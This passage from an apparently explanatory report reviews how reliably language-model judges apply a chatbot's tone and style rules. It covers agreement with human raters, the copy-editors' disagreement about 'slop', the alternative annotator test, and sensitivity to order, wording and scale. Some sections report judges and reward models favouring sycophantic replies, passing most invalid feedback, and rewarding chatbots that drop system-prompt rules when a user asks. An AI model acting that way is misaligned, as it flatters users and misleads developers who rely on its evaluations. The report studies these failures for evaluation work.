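These judges missed fewer than two violations in a hundred, but in the test by Wen and colleagues, an earlier model from the same family as GLM-4.7 had an F1 of only 0.53 on broken rules. Part of the difference comes from the share of violations in each test, since a higher share raises precision. Half of the replies in *SEQUOR*'s check were violations, and on that split GLM-4.7's rates give an F1 of 0.95. If a quarter of the verdicts were violations, as in *IF-RewardBench*, the same rates would give 0.88, which still leaves most of the gap unexplained.

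The main reason is probably how the violations came about. One of the rules is "All responses must be snarky". A model that deliberately breaks it writes an earnest, helpful answer that any reader can see isn't snarky. A model that tries to obey and fails is more likely to open with one dry remark and then drop the snark, or to be so mildly sarcastic that readers disagree. Deliberate violations are mostly complete, while natural ones are often partial, and Lee and colleagues found that judges let partial violations pass.

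The choice of rules also made the task easier. Canaverde and colleagues collected rules from real conversations, then removed those they considered subjective, such as "Write a creative response". They counted a rule as subjective if three judge models gave different verdicts on the same reply. All three were among the four models whose accuracy they later measured, so the test left out rules those three had disagreed about. The researchers also removed rules that models tend to follow without being told. That makes sense for testing whether models follow instructions, but it probably removes "be polite" and "be helpful" and keeps "Respond in a rap battle style". Rules for a chatbot's character look much more like the rules that were removed.

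The lower figures in the table's last column are also uncertain, because each reply was labelled by whether the writing model was told to follow or break the rule, and people checked only a sample. Breaking a rule on purpose is easy, but some of the rules are hard to follow, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and a ban on words of more than nine letters. Some of the replies labelled compliant that judges rejected may therefore have broken the rule, so the false alarm rate of 9% to 15% is probably too high.

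Deliberate violations still make a cheap first test. A judge that misses them is useless, so a developer can use them to weed out bad judges and prompts before paying people to label replies that the chatbot wrote while trying to follow the rules. The developer shouldn't assume that a judge will detect violations in those replies at the same rate.

### What to put in front of the judge

Wen and colleagues also asked their judges which of two replies followed the instruction better overall. This produced worse rankings than verdicts on each rule did. Gemini 3 Flash's tau was 0.51 with the overall question and 0.57 with the list of rules, and GLM-4.6's was 0.27 with the overall question and 0.42 with the list.

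Judges did especially badly on the general question when the system prompt and the user's request conflicted. In one case, the system prompt required a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asked for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The system prompt should have taken priority, but most judges tended to favor the reply that followed the user's request. On instructions from the source of that example, DeepSeek V3.2's tau was −0.47, meaning it ranked pairs of replies incorrectly far more often than correctly. Developers usually put rules about tone in the system prompt, so a judge that gives only an overall verdict may reward a chatbot for dropping its character as soon as a user asks it to. Giving the judge a list of the applicable rules largely avoids this problem because the list specifies which instruction counts.

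Judging rule by rule lost its advantage when judges had to pick the best of eight replies to each of 300 new requests. GPT-5 mini's picks obeyed 83.8% of the rules when it judged rule by rule and 85.7% when it compared whole replies. One likely reason is that yes-or-no verdicts often leave several replies tied for first place. The choice of judge made less difference here than expected from the earlier scores, since even the worst judge's picks obeyed 79.6% of the rules.

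Whether the judge gets the rules one at a time or all together seems to matter little. *IF-RewardBench* used a single request for the whole list. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the two methods with three judges on graded chemistry answers. Accuracy was 76% to 79% with one criterion at a time, and switching to the whole list changed it by −0.9 to +2.2 points, changes that could all be due to chance.

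How much text the judge reads can matter far more. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) collected 305 human verdicts on whether part of a document met a requirement, and 78 of them were failures. When Gemma 4 31B was given the full instructions and the whole document, it caught only 10 of the 78, with three false alarms. When it was given just the relevant passage and a short description of the task, it caught 33, with six false alarms. The comparison changed both the text and the description of the task, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

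These requirements concerned content, such as whether a section discusses the history of its subject, and it is easy to tell which passage they apply to. Rules about tone usually apply to the whole reply. But some soft rules apply to only one part, such as a ban on opening with a compliment or a rule about how to phrase a refusal, and a developer could show the judge only that part. Even when given the right passage, Gemma missed 45 of the 78 failures.

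### Asking the same judge again

In Lee and colleagues' repeated runs, consistency and accuracy were only loosely linked. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most consistent judge, changing fewer than 3% of its verdicts over five runs, but six other settings had a higher macro-F1. Lee and colleagues set randomness fairly high, which helps explain why the verdicts changed so much more than those Shergadwala collected with randomness at zero.

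Lee and colleagues tested four models both with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved macro-F1 by 0.02 to 0.05 for all four, but made three of them less stable. Haiku's share of changed verdicts rose from 2.9% to 14.1%. Reasoning may lead a judge to examine borderline cases more closely and to decide them differently each time.

The researchers then set randomness to zero and changed things that shouldn't affect the answer. Reordering the rules, changing their layout or rearranging the parts of the prompt altered 3% to 11% of verdicts. Rewording or reordering the reply altered 4% to 8%, even though people had confirmed that these edits left the labels unchanged. The changes corrected wrong verdicts about as often as they made right ones wrong, so an unstable verdict is more a sign of a doubtful case than of a bad prompt.

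If errors vary from run to run, a majority vote over several runs should remove some of them. Wen and colleagues found that voting helped both judges they tried. When the judges gave a verdict on each rule, GLM-4.6's tau rose from 0.42 to 0.48 with five votes and then stopped improving, while Qwen3 32B's rose only from 0.29 to 0.30. Qwen3 32B improved more on the general question about whole replies, from 0.129 to 0.165 with five votes.

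### Newer judges

None of these tests includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The newest judges in *IF-RewardBench* include Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and those in *MCJudgeBench* include Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *SEQUOR* tested only open models. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, so today's best models would probably beat these scores. That isn't guaranteed, because GPT-5 mini was slightly better at finding broken rules than the newer and larger GPT-5.1.

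*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, reports the most encouraging result for a recent judge. Six people checked 90 replies for a specific, named violation, with two people reading each reply. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The people's kappa with each other was within 0.05 of that, so by this measure the judge was about as good as another person.

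The kappa implies that the two answers were fairly evenly balanced, so a judge that always gave the same answer would have scored far below 86.7%. This makes the result much more impressive than a similar accuracy in *MCJudgeBench*. With only 90 replies, though, the true agreement could easily be seven points higher or lower. The question was also narrower than "does this reply have the right tone?", because the rubric named the fault to look for. A better model and a more precise question could each explain the good result. Nobody has yet tested the newest judges on a large set of natural replies with human labels for tone alone.

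Researchers often have to change judges without checking the new ones against people. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) tests its models on four older benchmarks that need a judge to decide whether each rule was followed. OpenAI had retired the judges that three of them specified, so the researchers used GPT-5.4 mini with the original prompts. It is probably a better judge than the GPT-4 versions it replaced, but any agreement with people that the benchmarks' creators measured applies only to the old judges. Likewise, a developer who upgrades the judge behind a style check won't know how well the new one agrees with people until it is checked against replies that people have labeled.

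## When expert readers disagree about bad style

Human labels can serve as a standard for a judge if people mostly agree on them, as they did in the tests of separate instructions. But professionals may disagree about whether a text is badly written, and then it is unclear what a judge should match. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. "Slop" is a popular word for the generic, low-quality writing that people associate with AI, so a developer who tells a chatbot not to sound like AI is in effect writing a rule against slop.

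The researchers first asked 19 people to define "slop". Most worked in writing or language research, and 11 had come across the word in this sense before. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven errors, seven repetition and only three tone. The researchers reduced the answers to seven codes, one for each type of fault.

They then hired five professional copy-editors, who tried out the codes on 20 texts and met to discuss them. Three of the five did the rest of the work. To measure agreement, all three read the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers to search queries. Journalists wrote some of the articles and language models wrote others. For each text, an editor first said whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and gave them codes. The table shows how much the editors agreed on whether a text had each fault.

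| Code | What it covers | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False or misleading claims | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Density | Many words, little information | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the question or purpose | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Bias | One-sidedness, or detachment where a view is needed | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Poor organisation | 0.11 | 0.51 |
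| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language, or the wrong manner for the context | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The editors agreed about tone no more than they would have by chance. One editor found a tone problem in 11 of the 55 texts, another in 14 and the third in 26. The first two both found problems in 3 of the same texts, and each overlapped with the third on 6. These counts are derived from the published figures. If the editors had picked the same numbers of texts at random, the first two would have overlapped on about 3 texts, the first and third on about 5, and the second and third on about 7.

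Shaib and colleagues' threshold for dependable labels, an AC1 above 0.5, is too lenient, as the results for the density code show. Two of the editors found a density problem in only 7% of the texts between them, so they almost always agreed that there was no problem (AC1 0.94). The third editor found density problems far more often, and had an AC1 of only 0.23 and 0.30 with the other two.

The editors agreed no better on whether a text was slop overall, with kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs. On average, they called 36% of texts slop. That is not rare, though the researchers caution that kappa, which falls when a label is rare, looks poor because slop was uncommon. Agreement was also poor by AC1, whose three values average 0.15, the same as two editors would get by each labelling a random 36% of the texts as slop. One pair did better on the news articles alone, with a kappa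 of 0.29.

### Same passage, different complaint

The editors seem to have agreed more about where the faults were. On average, 64% to 80% of the text that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's highlighting. This measure overstates agreement, because it was calculated by paragraph and counts it as full agreement when neither editor marked anything. That may be why the two editors who marked the least had the highest score. The editors' discussion after the trial round is further evidence, since it showed that they had disagreed mostly about terms and how much to mark, and less about which passages were faulty.

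For example, editors could disagree about the chatbot's advice to "leverage the second paragraph to foreground your competencies". One might call it a tone problem because it is jargon, and another a density problem because it says little. A third might highlight it but not think it bad enough to judge the whole reply bad.

The editors also differed in how much they marked and in what mattered to them. One highlighted an average of 12.6 passages per news article, while the others averaged 5.9 and 3.7. One editor's overall verdicts were associated with problems of density, relevance, factuality and bias, and another's only with density. For the third, no single code reliably predicted the verdict. These differences remained after three rounds of guided discussion, so more discussion probably wouldn't have removed them.

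### What GPT-5 flagged

Shaib and colleagues gave three models the editors' guide and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each text.

| Judge | Texts called slop | Precision | Recall | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.01 |

People called about 35% of the texts slop, so a judge that flagged texts at random would have a precision of about 0.35. GPT-5's precision was 0.38, which is hardly better. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models do a poor job of identifying slop.

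The kappas alone don't justify that conclusion. GPT-5's 0.01 is in the middle of the range for pairs of editors, so an editor judged against another editor might have scored no better. The editors' agreement about slop is so close to zero that this comparison can't distinguish a good judge from a useless one. The same comparison is more informative in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. On one of the main labels, the judge had a kappa of only 0.52 with an expert, but two experts had a kappa of 0.54 with each other, so the judge was about as good as a second expert.

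GPT-5 called 8% of texts slop and people called about 35%, a gap that doesn't depend on whether readers agree about particular texts. It explains much of the low recall, because a judge that flags 8% of texts can catch at most 23% of the ones people flag. A developer who used GPT-5's verdicts to estimate how much slop a chatbot produces would get less than a quarter of the editors' figure. GPT-5 is lenient by the editors' standard, but another group of readers might set a different one.

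GPT-5 seems to be lenient in its overall verdict, since it readily finds faults when asked. In another test on news articles, the researchers gave it one code at a time and asked it to copy out the faulty passages. It found at least one fault in 80% of articles, compared with 82% for people. People also mark faults in many articles that they don't consider slop, but GPT-5 has a much higher threshold for calling an article slop.

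This second test also shows much higher agreement about which articles have a problem, but its precision of 0.81 and recall of 0.83 are close to what random marking could produce. If people mark 82% of articles and a model marks a random 80%, its precision will be about 0.82 and its recall about 0.80. The F1 scores for individual codes are between 0.80 and 0.90, but most of them are hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. For example, people reportedly marked bias in 14% of articles and GPT-5 in 91%. With those rates, F1 can't exceed 0.27, yet the reported score is 0.84. The rates and the scores may come from different sets of articles. If the rates are right, GPT-5 marked every type of fault more often than people did, including tone (77% against 56%).

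GPT-5 mostly marked different words from the editors. Averaged over the seven codes, the editors also highlighted 16% of the text GPT-5 highlighted, and GPT-5 highlighted only 3% of the text they did. With the full guide in one prompt, these figures are 14% and 11% in the paper's table but 8% and 12% in its text. The table and text also differ on the effect of adding five worked examples. In the table, which covers every version of the prompt, the examples made almost no difference (13% and 10%).

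The editors' disagreements probably don't fully explain this low overlap, because a much smaller model, Qwen-7B, reached 32% and 30% after the researchers trained it for the task. It may have learned only how much text the editors tend to highlight, but it may also have learned preferences they share that GPT-5 doesn't apply when given the written guide.

### Narrower questions

One response is to replace "is this slop?" with questions about particular habits. For example, chatbots are known for denying one thing to assert something grander, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". A developer could ban this "not X but Y" pattern, and the ban looks almost like a hard rule because a program can search for the words.

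In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) tested such a program on 206 Italian passages of about 150 words each. Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself for effect. Two people, one of them the author, independently decided which candidates were real examples of the figure. They agreed 66% of the time (kappa 0.35), which is better than the copy-editors did on tone but still low for a rule about a single construction. The figure is hard to identify because people use the same words for ordinary contrast. For example, "The meeting is not on Tuesday but on Wednesday" corrects a mistake, and no reader would object to it.

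After the two readers resolved their disagreements, the program's precision was 0.82 on text by language models and 0.17 on text by people. The published totals work out to 18 correct flags out of 22 on model text and 5 out of 29 on human text. The flags are right more often on model text because models use the pattern for effect more often than people do.

This matters to a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot overuses the figure compared with people. Across 26 model passages and 180 human ones, the program flagged the figure about five times as often per passage in the model text. For flags that people confirmed, the ratio is about 25 to 1, so false alarms in the human text make the difference look much smaller. The exact ratio is very uncertain because it depends on five confirmed examples and ignores the ones the program missed. Overall, the program found only 52% of the real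 examples.

Agreement is very high on some narrow questions. In *SlopShape* (2026), a study of how to identify AI-written commercial web pages, two people answered questions about 20 specific features of each post. Their kappa was 0.94, and the judge's average kappa with them was 0.95. They checked only 12 posts and both had ties to the company involved, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

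People can agree even on questions about tone. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, had a judge sort stories by genre, style (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy) and tone (humorous, somber or neutral). The judge agreed with people 90% of the time, and people agreed with each other 92% of the time. People comparing two chatbots' answers also agreed well about which one suited a given user. The copy-editors had a harder task because they had to decide whether a single text's tone was bad enough to mark, and readers who agree that a reply is cheerful can still disagree about whether it is too cheerful.

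The drawback of narrow questions is that someone has to choose and weight them. *SlopBench* (2026) avoids the disagreement about slop by counting only surface patterns, such as repeated openings, inflated phrases and paragraph rhythm. It ranks 18 models on 112 writing tasks, but the ranking changes with the kind of writing and the weight given to each pattern. Readers who disagree about slop could also disagree about those weights.

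### What to do with the disagreement

A developer who can't narrow the rule still needs a reference label for each text, and usually gets it by majority vote. This works well if there is a right answer that people sometimes miss. If three editors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Voting works badly if the editors have different standards, because the result depends on who is on the panel.

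The number of texts that count as having a tone problem depends heavily on the voting rule. The published figures imply that at least one editor found one in 39 of the 55 texts (71%), at least two did in 9 (16%), and all three did in 3 (5%). The same judge could look very lenient if one editor's vote is enough for a violation and far too strict if all three must agree.

Another method is to label each reply with the share of readers who object to it and have the judge predict that share. The developer can then decide separately how many objections are too many. For a rule against condescension, it may be reasonable to fail a reply that offends one reader in four, even though a majority vote would pass it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, make a similar point about hate speech, which only one sensitive reader, often from an underrepresented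 group, may notice.

A developer who wants to keep the spread of readers' judgments needs more readers, because a panel of three will be unanimous one time in four even when half of all readers would object to a reply. The developer also needs some evidence that the disagreement is stable, and can get it by asking the same people to label some replies again a few weeks later. If they often change their labels, part of the spread is noise.

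### Could the judge replace one of the readers?

Calderon and colleagues propose a different test, which asks whether a judge represents a group of readers as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three people, and 50 to 100 texts are usually enough. For the slop labels, it would work like this:

1. Leave out one editor and keep the other two as the standard.
2. On each text, check whether the judge or the left-out editor matches more of the remaining editors. If they match equally many, both get credit.
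3. Work out the share of texts on which the judge did at least as well as the editor, $\rho^{\text{judge}}$, and the share on which the editor did at least as well as the judge, $\rho^{\text{editor}}$.
4. Test whether $\rho^{\text{judge}}>\rho^{\text{editor}}-\varepsilon$ by more than chance would explain. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is. The suggested values are 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they have some training and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
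5. Repeat for each editor, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

This test is useful because it doesn't require more agreement from a judge than people achieve. Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all now old, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The results varied with the question. In one dataset, experts had rated replies to queer teenagers seeking emotional support on ten qualities. Every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other qualities. The researchers note that the models tended to fail when a rating required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

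The test can pass a useless judge when people hardly agree. Suppose that three editors each call a random 36% of texts slop, which is close to what Shaib and colleagues found, and that a judge never flags anything. The judge differs from the left-out editor only on the 36% of texts that this editor flags. On those texts, the other two editors both say "not slop" 41% of the time, which favours the judge, and both say "slop" 13% of the time, which favours the left-out editor. When they split, the result is a tie. Over all the texts, the judge is closer to the other two editors on 15%, the left-out editor is closer on 5%, and they tie on 80%. With 55 texts, the judge would probably pass even with an allowance of 0.1.

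Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that a model that always gave the top score would pass when tested on a set of summaries that people gave the top consistency score 89% of the time. They suggest weighting the texts so that rare labels count as much as common ones. They also advise researchers to report how well people agreed and, if agreement was low, to use a small allowance and more texts.

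*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the test, replaces one person's label on each text with the judge's and measures whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, a judge passes if the panel's disagreement rises by at most 10%. The measure of agreement corrects for chance, and the same people don't have to label every text. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each judge, they passed in 95. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where people's agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there may be no shared opinion for a judge to preserve. Agreement on the slop verdicts is below 0.2, as is agreement on all seven codes when measured by kappa.

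When agreement is that low, a developer can still choose one person's taste as the standard. Calderon and colleagues describe a single-expert version of their test, which checks whether the judge matches the expert better than other people do. For a rule about a chatbot's character, the expert could be the rule's author. The judge would then have to predict the author's verdicts at least about as well as the author's colleagues can. The author should also label some replies twice, since we can't expect a judge to match a standard that changes from week to week.

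## Repeating the judgment and changing what should not matter

A developer with few or no human labels can still learn something about a judge. The developer can repeat the same question, or change something irrelevant to the rule, such as the order of two replies or a synonym in the prompt, and see whether the verdict changes.

Like repeating the judgment, changing something that should not matter can reveal an unreliable judge but can't show that a judge is reliable. Suppose swapping the order of two replies changes the judge's choice on 10% of pairs. One of the two choices on each of those pairs must be wrong, whichever reply is better, so the judge's average error rate over the two orders is at least 5%. The rate could be much higher, because the judge may make the same mistake in both orders.

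### The same verdict for different reasons

Shergadwala tested whether models give the same verdict when they judge the same text repeatedly, using two workplace applications. One wrote performance reviews from a manager's notes, and the other wrote "career vision statements" from a worker's history and goals. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small DeepSeek model) wrote 320 texts about invented employees. The same models then judged every text 90 times. On 12 of the 14 subjective rules, including those on constructive tone and empathy, the repeated verdicts always agreed.

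That is remarkably stable, but the conditions favoured it. Shergadwala set the judges' randomness to zero, unlike Lee and colleagues, whose judges changed their verdicts more often. The texts may also have been easy to judge, because the models wrote them to follow the rules and few were probably borderline. The study doesn't report how often the judges answered "yes".

The judges' reasons varied much more than their verdicts. The table shows how often a judge gave its most common reason for a verdict on the same text:

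| Rule | Runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Punchy slogan | 83% |
| No corporate jargon | 76% |
| Constructive tone | 71% |
| Shows empathy | 53% |
| Motivational tone | 47% |
| No absolute terms | 47% |
| Encourages improvement | 40% |
| Professional yet accessible | 36% |
| Action-oriented | 35% |

To decide whether two reasons matched, a program first shortened each one. For a word limit, it kept only the number the judge gave, and for most other rules with a right answer, it kept only the words the judge quoted. For subjective rules, it kept the whole statement except punctuation and common words. A small language model then converted each result into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program grouped nearly identical lists. The score is the share of runs in the largest group.

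This method is too strict for rules about tone. Shergadwala set the matching threshold high enough to separate "155" from "156" and used the same threshold for sentences. "The tone is supportive" and "it praises her work and looks ahead" could therefore count as different reasons, although both may fairly describe the same text. If a text contains no absolute terms, the judge has nothing to quote and its reasons can hardly differ except in phrasing, yet the rule against such terms scored only 47%. The score also depends on the number of runs. For constructive tone it rose from 62% with five runs to 71% with all 90, while for the word limit on performance reviews it fell from 33% to 19%.

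The figures of 35% to 83% are weak evidence that a judge's basis for passing a text changes, because a verdict on tone can have several good reasons and a person asked twice might also mention different ones. It would be more useful to have people check whether each stated reason is true of the text, a check that the judges' shifting word counts would fail.

### Changing the order, the wording or the judge

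Norman and colleagues ran a much larger test, with about 541,000 judgments on three sets of paired replies. They ran 16 of their 21 judges repeatedly, showing them each pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed the median judge's choice on 9% of the pairs in MT-Bench and 17% of those in JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o mini changed its choice on 13% of the MT-Bench pairs and 38% of the JudgeBench pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often on the harder set. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count a preference only if the judge picks the same reply both times. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which corrections of this kind raised judges' consistency from about 60% to 85%.

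The gap that Norman and colleagues found between raw agreement and kappa averaged 39 percentage points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, a set of pairs in which one reply is known to be better. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can be checked by working out what kappa would be if chance were the only difference. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, assuming balanced labels:

| Set | Raw agreement | Reported kappa | Kappa if only chance mattered |
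|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| JudgeBench | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| RewardBench | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Chance explains nearly all of the gap on RewardBench but less than a quarter of it on MT-Bench, where the omitted ties probably account for the rest. A developer who lets people answer "equally warm" should decide in advance how to count those answers.

When a judge reads only one reply at a time, a developer can't swap the order of replies but can still vary the prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typing errors to the prompt, inserted line breaks or replaced words with synonyms. They used a statistical model to estimate the underlying quality of each text from all its scores, then measured how much quality varied among texts with the same score. Unless that spread differed by less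 than 10% from prompt to prompt, they considered the judge too sensitive to wording. None of the seven judges met this standard when scoring how natural or how engaging a chatbot's replies were, and only two met it for the fluency of summaries. Some missed it narrowly, as the best results for naturalness and engagingness were 11%. The measure doesn't show how many scores changed.

Wording probably matters less when the judge has a correct answer to compare with. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small judge models the correct answers to maths, science and general questions and told them to be "strict", "lenient" and so on while checking other answers. The accuracy of the best judges changed by at most 0.55%. A rule about tone comes with no correct answer, so a word like "strict" could shift the pass mark more.

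A developer can also check a judgment by giving the same task to a different model. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 judged whether a chatbot had taken a side in 300 conversations, some with users who pushed their own opinions. The four judges had identical instructions, yet any two of them disagreed on 10% to 22% of the conversations. At least one judge is wrong in each disagreement, so the average error rate of two judges must be at least 5% to 11%, depending on the pair. The disagreements were mostly about replies between neutral and slightly partisan, and the study concludes that no judge was systematically biased. Without human labels, though, it can't rule out a bias that all four share. Judges also disagree when they apply developers' own written rules.

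### The grading scale

The range of a scale shouldn't matter either, if a judge just converts the same opinion into different numbers. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The items came from six benchmarks, whose subjects included toxicity, moral choices, summaries and chatbot answers.

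They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. It is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater consistently scores higher than the other. The table compares the people's average score for each item with the models' average:

| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
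| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0-to-5 scale did best, but its lead over 0 to 100 is negligible. Part of the drop on the 0-to-10 scale may come from the human raters, who also agreed slightly less with each other on it. On chatbot answers alone, 0 to 10 gave the highest agreement (0.57, against 0.52 for 0 to 5), but with only 25 items, that could easily be chance. With randomness nearly off, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people about equally well on all three scales (0.75 to 0.76). A 0-to-5 scale is a sensible default, but switching to it will not make a poor judge reliable.

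The kind of question mattered much more. The correlation between people and models was only about 0.5 for chatbot answers on any scale, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 for toxicity. The models also agreed with each other much less than people did on open-ended quality. The reliability of the group's average score was 0.90 for people and 0.63 for models on chatbot answers, and 0.93 and 0.57 on summaries. Part of this gap arises because there were 12 people and only six models, and an average over more raters is more reliable. But the estimated reliability of a single rater was still higher for people, at about 0.43 compared with 0.22 for a model on chatbot answers, and 0.53 compared with 0.18 on summaries.

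Individual models also scored chatbot answers less consistently across the three scales (0.74 on average) than toxicity (0.95). Li and colleagues attribute this to the scale, but some of the inconsistency is probably ordinary variation between runs, because the models ran with considerable randomness. The study doesn't report how well the models repeated their scores on one scale.

### Judges that approve too much

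A developer can detect a judge that approves nearly everything by comparing its verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable texts, though this does require human labels. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 14 models in *Beyond Consensus*. Most recognised over 96% of valid outputs but typically under 25% of invalid ones.

The task was very different from judging tone. Models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the judges decided whether each comment was valid. An invalid comment might suggest a wrong correction or refer to code that the student had not written. A judge therefore had to understand what the student meant the program to do and what it actually did.

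Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that approved 96% of the valid comments and caught 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but rejected 16% of the valid ones. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid comments, so no vote among them could have caught those.

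Jain and colleagues then tried to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. They had human labels for six of the models, and the table shows how far each method's estimate was off, in percentage points:

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Single judge, worst case | 17.6 |
| Majority of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority, after repairing badly formatted answers | 4.8 |
| Reject if any 4 of the 14 judges object | 2.8 |
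| Correct for each judge's error rates, using human labels | 1.2 |

Letting four judges overrule the rest gave a good estimate of the share of invalid comments but was a poor way to find them. It caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments and rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. With 7.5% of comments invalid, it would reject about 6.5% of all comments, but only 36% of those rejected would be invalid. The estimate is close because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, but they wouldn't if the share of invalid comments changed much.

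The correction in the last row used human labels for five models to estimate the share for the sixth. Its error of 1.2 points seems to be an average over the six models, while the 2.8 above it is the largest of six errors, so its advantage is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Without human labels, its error was 15.8 points. Labelling the comments of five of the models took about 200 hours.

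Judges of tone may be less lenient than this, because people can recognise gross flattery without knowing how to program, and it is probably easier for a model to recognise too. The prompt also described the comments as a teaching assistant's, which may have made the judges more likely to accept them. Evidence on soft rules is mixed. GPT-5 labelled far fewer texts as slop than the copy-editors did, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled too many texts as informal. A developer needs to measure leniency for each rule rather than rely on the figure of 25%.

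### Length, lists and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, changed one feature of a reply at a time to see which features judges favor. GPT-4o rewrote replies to make them longer, put them in lists, or add jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. It then rewrote each new version to remove the feature. Both replies in each pair were therefore rewrites that differed mainly in that feature. In one example, a plain reply about the benefits of exercise becomes one that opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

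The researchers tested seven models on 100 pairs for each feature. Three were prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and four were reward models, which learn from people's choices between replies and give each reply a score that developers use in training. Three people also compared the replies in each pair, and their majority view served as the reference.

The prompted judges preferred the sycophantic reply about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time, so a judge must disagree with people on at least a quarter of the pairs. The gap may be slightly inflated because people could call a pair a tie, which the study's formula counts as not preferring the sycophantic reply.

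Overall, models chose lists 89.5% of the time and longer replies 60.1% of the time. The preference for lists is a minor fault, since people liked them nearly as much. The results for jargon and vagueness are more worrying for a plain-language rule, because the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of those pairs, a worse match than chance would give.

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length. For all 21 of their judges, the correlation between a reply's extra length and the judge's choice was below 0.011. Newer judges may be less biased toward length, but the two studies also measured different things. Norman and colleagues compared separate replies that happened to differ in length, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a reply with a padded version of itself. Correlations so close to zero are a little surprising, because a longer answer often contains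 more information, and a good judge would sometimes prefer it for that reason.

To reduce these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the reward models extra training on pairs in which the worse reply had been rewritten to show one of the faults. On average, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% of pairs to 32.5%, but the effect varied widely:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
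|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The training made the reward models' results on sycophancy slightly worse, measured against people's preferences. These models already chose sycophantic replies less often than people did, and the training widened the gap. The researchers didn't try the method on the prompted judges, which were the ones that favoured sycophancy. A developer who wants less flattery than the average reader tolerates might welcome the change, since a rule against flattery may deliberately differ from what people prefer.

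In the experiment, judges also chose the better reply, which is a different task from deciding whether a reply flatters the user. A judge that likes flattery may still recognise it when a rule forbids it. Liking flattery is a greater risk when a judge ranks replies by warmth, because it may rank flattering replies higher even though nobody asked it about flattery.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) is more favourable to judges. It acknowledges their biases but concludes from earlier studies that, on subjective questions, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. However, a judge can reach that level of agreement and still favour flattery. Averaging over many replies won't remove that bias, though it does even out people's scattered disagreements.

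### A judge's own style

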